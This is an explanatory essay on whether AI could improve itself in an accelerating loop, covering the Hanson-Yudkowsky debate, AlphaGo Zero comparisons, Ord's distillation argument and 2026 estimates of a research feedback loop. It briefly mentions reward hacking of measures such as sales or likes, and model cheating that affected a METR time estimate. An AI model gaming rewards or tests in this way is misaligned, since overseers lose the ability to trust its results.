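Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He pointed out that computer science has produced many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions by linear regression, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so one more good tool is little evidence that the last tool needed will arrive soon.

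By that standard, hardly any single success could count against Hanson. A reader who leaned towards his view proposed the better test of whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex. Language models have since met part of that test. Much of their ability comes from one large network of a fairly simple design, and they handle a wide range of tasks. But they needed enormous amounts of human text and computing power.

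*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post written after GPT-4's release, reviewed the debate and scored the predictions that later events had tested.

| Disputed point | Whose view the post favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a hand-built database of facts, called Cyc, was a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Machine learning overtook it |
| Whether AI would arrive before digital copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, slightly | Brain copies are as distant as in 2008 |
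| Whether AI systems would find it easy to share what they learn | Hanson | Most systems now use similar networks |
| Whether one project's improvements would help others | Hanson | A better network design helps with speech, images and text |
| Whether algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Progress after 2012 depended on far more computing |
| Whether AI can skip accumulated human knowledge | Neither | AlphaGo Zero did, but language models train on a large share of human writing |

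The post concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. Several commenters disputed the row on sharing, since two language models can't simply exchange what they have learned, and developers mostly train new systems from scratch. One commenter credited Yudkowsky with expecting general designs and a fairly early arrival of AI, and Hanson with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

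The last row bears most directly on self-play, and reasoning models have added evidence on it. The leading ones all start from human text, which favours Hanson. A developer can train a model on that text in months, though, so human knowledge turned out to be necessary but quick to acquire. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2017, observing that people pass on to one another what took centuries to discover.

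### The claims about reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 revived the comparison with Go. Gwern Branwen, who described how one model generation's solutions could train the next, tried to explain why OpenAI's staff had become so optimistic in January 2025 by comparing their position to watching AlphaGo's rating keep rising. He suggested they might believe they had crossed a threshold beyond which their models could soon automate AI research.

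Gwern was describing what he thought OpenAI believed. He added that he did not think the company had built human-level AI or was about to. He wrote that until the new skills carried over to very different tasks, the method might be a trick that raises test scores once, after which progress returns to its usual pace.

*OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, an earlier forum post, describes how such a jump could happen. AlphaZero gained its ability from computation alone, without additional data. If reasoning training also stopped needing human labels, anyone could use it to make a published model much stronger than it was when the company judged it safe to release. The Llama and Qwen models that learned from R1 later showed how much a released model can improve, but they learned from a stronger model, so their gains are not evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

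In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord made the most explicit case for such a loop. A developer would apply AlphaGo Zero's cycle to a model such as GPT-4o, replacing tree search with long reasoning. Each round might take much less time than training a new model from scratch. Ord wrote that this would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement, and that with language models it could extend to general intelligence.

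Ord also gives a rule of thumb for roughly estimating what one round of amplification and distillation could be worth. On a logarithmic scale, extra compute spent on answering is worth about 0.7 times as much as extra compute spent on pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A model that thinks 100 times longer would then match one with about 25 times the pre-training compute. Pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so one perfect round would equal about two years of that growth.

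Real distillation retains much less of the gain from search, only about a sixth in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A loop with losses on that scale would need many rounds to match one round of perfect distillation. Ord himself says the loop might also plateau quickly, need ever larger models, take too long per round or require years of engineering.

If the loop did work, outsiders might not notice at first. Ord points out that the EU's AI Act requires oversight only when a company deploys a model, so a developer could run the loop many times internally before regulators or the public saw the result.

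### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly for methods like AlphaGo Zero's. They think imitating people cannot lead to superhuman ability in many important fields, because human data contains no discoveries that people haven't made yet. A model trained 300 years ago on the best human reasoning would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. Only experiments could have taken it further.

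Human raters set a similar limit. If a person scores each proposal before anyone tries it, a system can't learn strategies that the person fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from the consequences of actions. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from simulated measurements of strength. They also expect systems to learn over months or years instead of in short exchanges, and to build models of the world that predict the effects of their actions.

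Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million of its own. But it practised on problems that people had written, and Lean checked its proofs, so the example supports the case only for fields with an exact checker.

Critics of the Go comparison reply that Go offered a rare combination of a score that the program could not cheat and as much practice data as the developer could pay for. Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that game-playing systems did not move from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones, but they think that systems that can act through computers, with rewards tied to measurable outcomes, can now do so.

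The outcomes Silver and Sutton list vary widely in speed and reliability. A materials simulator can return a result in seconds, but a language exam may come twice a year, and a measure such as sales or "likes" is open to reward hacking. A learned model of the world could shorten the wait, as MuZero's did, but MuZero corrected its predictions against billions of frames of real play. Their argument is therefore stronger on how far learning could go than on how soon it will get there.

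### When a loop keeps going

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that "positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." The outcome depends on how each round's gain compares with the previous one. The table shows four loops that each gain 50 points in their first round.

| Pattern | First four gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
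| Each round closes half the remaining gap to 100 | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| The gain is 50 divided by the number of the round | 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 | 146 | 259 |
| Each round gains as much as the last | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Each round gains 10% more than the last | 50, 55, 60.5, 66.6 | 797 | 6.9 million |

The loop that closes half the remaining gap each round has almost stopped improving after about ten rounds. The loop whose gains are divided by the round number never stops improving, but each doubling of the number of rounds adds only about 35 points. Both have gained 75 points after two rounds, so a short record isn't enough to distinguish them. Equal and growing gains are also hard to distinguish early on, with totals of 150 and 165.5 points after three rounds.

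AlphaGo Zero's rating rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of training time, so the gain per game kept falling. Ord's essay for Forethought describes the end of the 40-day run as a plateau, where the network could learn almost nothing more from the search, but the ratings suggest it was still improving, only more slowly. In Hex, by contrast, the best programs reached perfect play and stopped improving.

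A Go program can't improve beyond perfect play. Mathematics, programming and scientific research have no known equivalent limit, since solving one problem usually leads to harder ones. A training loop in those fields could keep improving a model long after a Go program would have stopped improving.

A language model's self-training loop could also stop improving much earlier, because it depends on how well answers are checked, the supply of suitable problems and the range of answers the model already produces. R-Diverse's gains, for example, fell from 2.7 points per round to about 1 while scores were still near 50%, so the tests' maximum score doesn't explain the slowdown.

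The speed of progress also depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop with three quantities: how much a better system speeds up research, how much harder each further improvement becomes, and the delay before an improvement leads to faster research. AlphaGo Zero completed 100 rounds in about a day and a half. If each round needed a new generation of language model and each generation took six months, 100 rounds would take 50 years. Reinforcement learning updates a model at every step, so it provides a fast loop within each generation, but changes to the model's size or basic design have to wait for the next generation.

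Playing better Go also strengthened AlphaGo Zero's search, but it did not make the system any better at designing neural networks or training methods. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computation came from Wu's ideas, not from a stronger Go program. An AI system that becomes good at AI research could improve its own training method, which would make the next improvement easier to find. The speed and slowdown of AlphaGo Zero's loop are not direct evidence about such a system.

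### How strong the research loop is in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong this research loop is. It starts with *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. Better efficiency gives more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements, but each discovery may make the next one harder.

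They measure the combined effect with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Here it is the response of the speed of improvement to the level of efficiency already reached, with outside inputs such as staff and computing held fixed. Suppose that efficiency rises fourfold:

- At an elasticity of 0.5, improvements arrive twice as fast. That is slow relative to the higher level, so the percentage growth rate halves.
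- At 1, they arrive four times as fast, and the growth rate stays the same.
- At 1.5, they arrive eight times as fast, and the growth rate doubles.

Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if the elasticity is above 1. It continues but slows down if the elasticity is below 1, unless companies keep adding people and computing power. If the elasticity stays constant below 1, efficiency eventually grows by the same factor each time the elapsed time doubles, so its curve has the same shape as AlphaGo Zero's learning curve.

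The elasticity has two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second is the loop through AI itself. Its strength is the effect of efficiency on ability multiplied by the effect of ability on research, so weakness in either effect weakens the loop.

#### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. From past data, they estimate that efficiency and research effort each grow about threefold a year, and that capability responds to efficiency with an elasticity of about 6.5. On these estimates, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

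Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rose by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

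The result is sensitive to its inputs. One cited estimate puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, these come to 2% to 4% per point, which is below even the lower threshold.

The average may also hide a recent rise in the return. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the return over those points would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They estimate that it had not begun by September 2026.

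#### Evidence on both sides

Other measures suggest that AI's part in research is growing. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its models from 2025. It also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. All these figures come from companies that sell the models, and the number of lines is a poor measure of the code's value.

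The strongest evidence against acceleration concerns the inputs that AI can't easily multiply. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some better algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, so a burst of new ideas might bring little until companies had more chips. Building more capacity depends on money, electricity and local consent. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

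In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the rate of growth of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These are forecasts of different events, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast if computing power were the bottleneck.

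### Progress on checkable tasks and elsewhere

AI progress can also speed up in some kinds of work and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter for the wider economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. They expect progress to accelerate first in tasks that a computer can easily check, including software, games and mathematics, and think other work could lag behind.

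AI research already shows some of this unevenness. Companies report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. An optimisation problem has a score that shows whether the latest attempt is better. Even there, the measured gain can exceed the real one. For example, METR's time estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

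An acceleration limited to checkable work might also be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal resources, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts total resource use to 55% of what it was, and eliminating it cuts the total to 50%. After that, progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a *growth spurt*. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

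Faster progress on tasks with checkable answers could still spread to other fields. A system built to score well on narrow problems might discover how to train models on far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce. Revenue from programming tools also pays for chips that train more general models, so gains in programming could lead to gains elsewhere.

AI's measured effects on the wider economy are small so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 company executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. New technologies often take years to change how firms work, so the survey is weak evidence about what the models can do. But it shows that test results can improve long before results in ordinary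 businesses, which have no simulator or clear winner to learn from.
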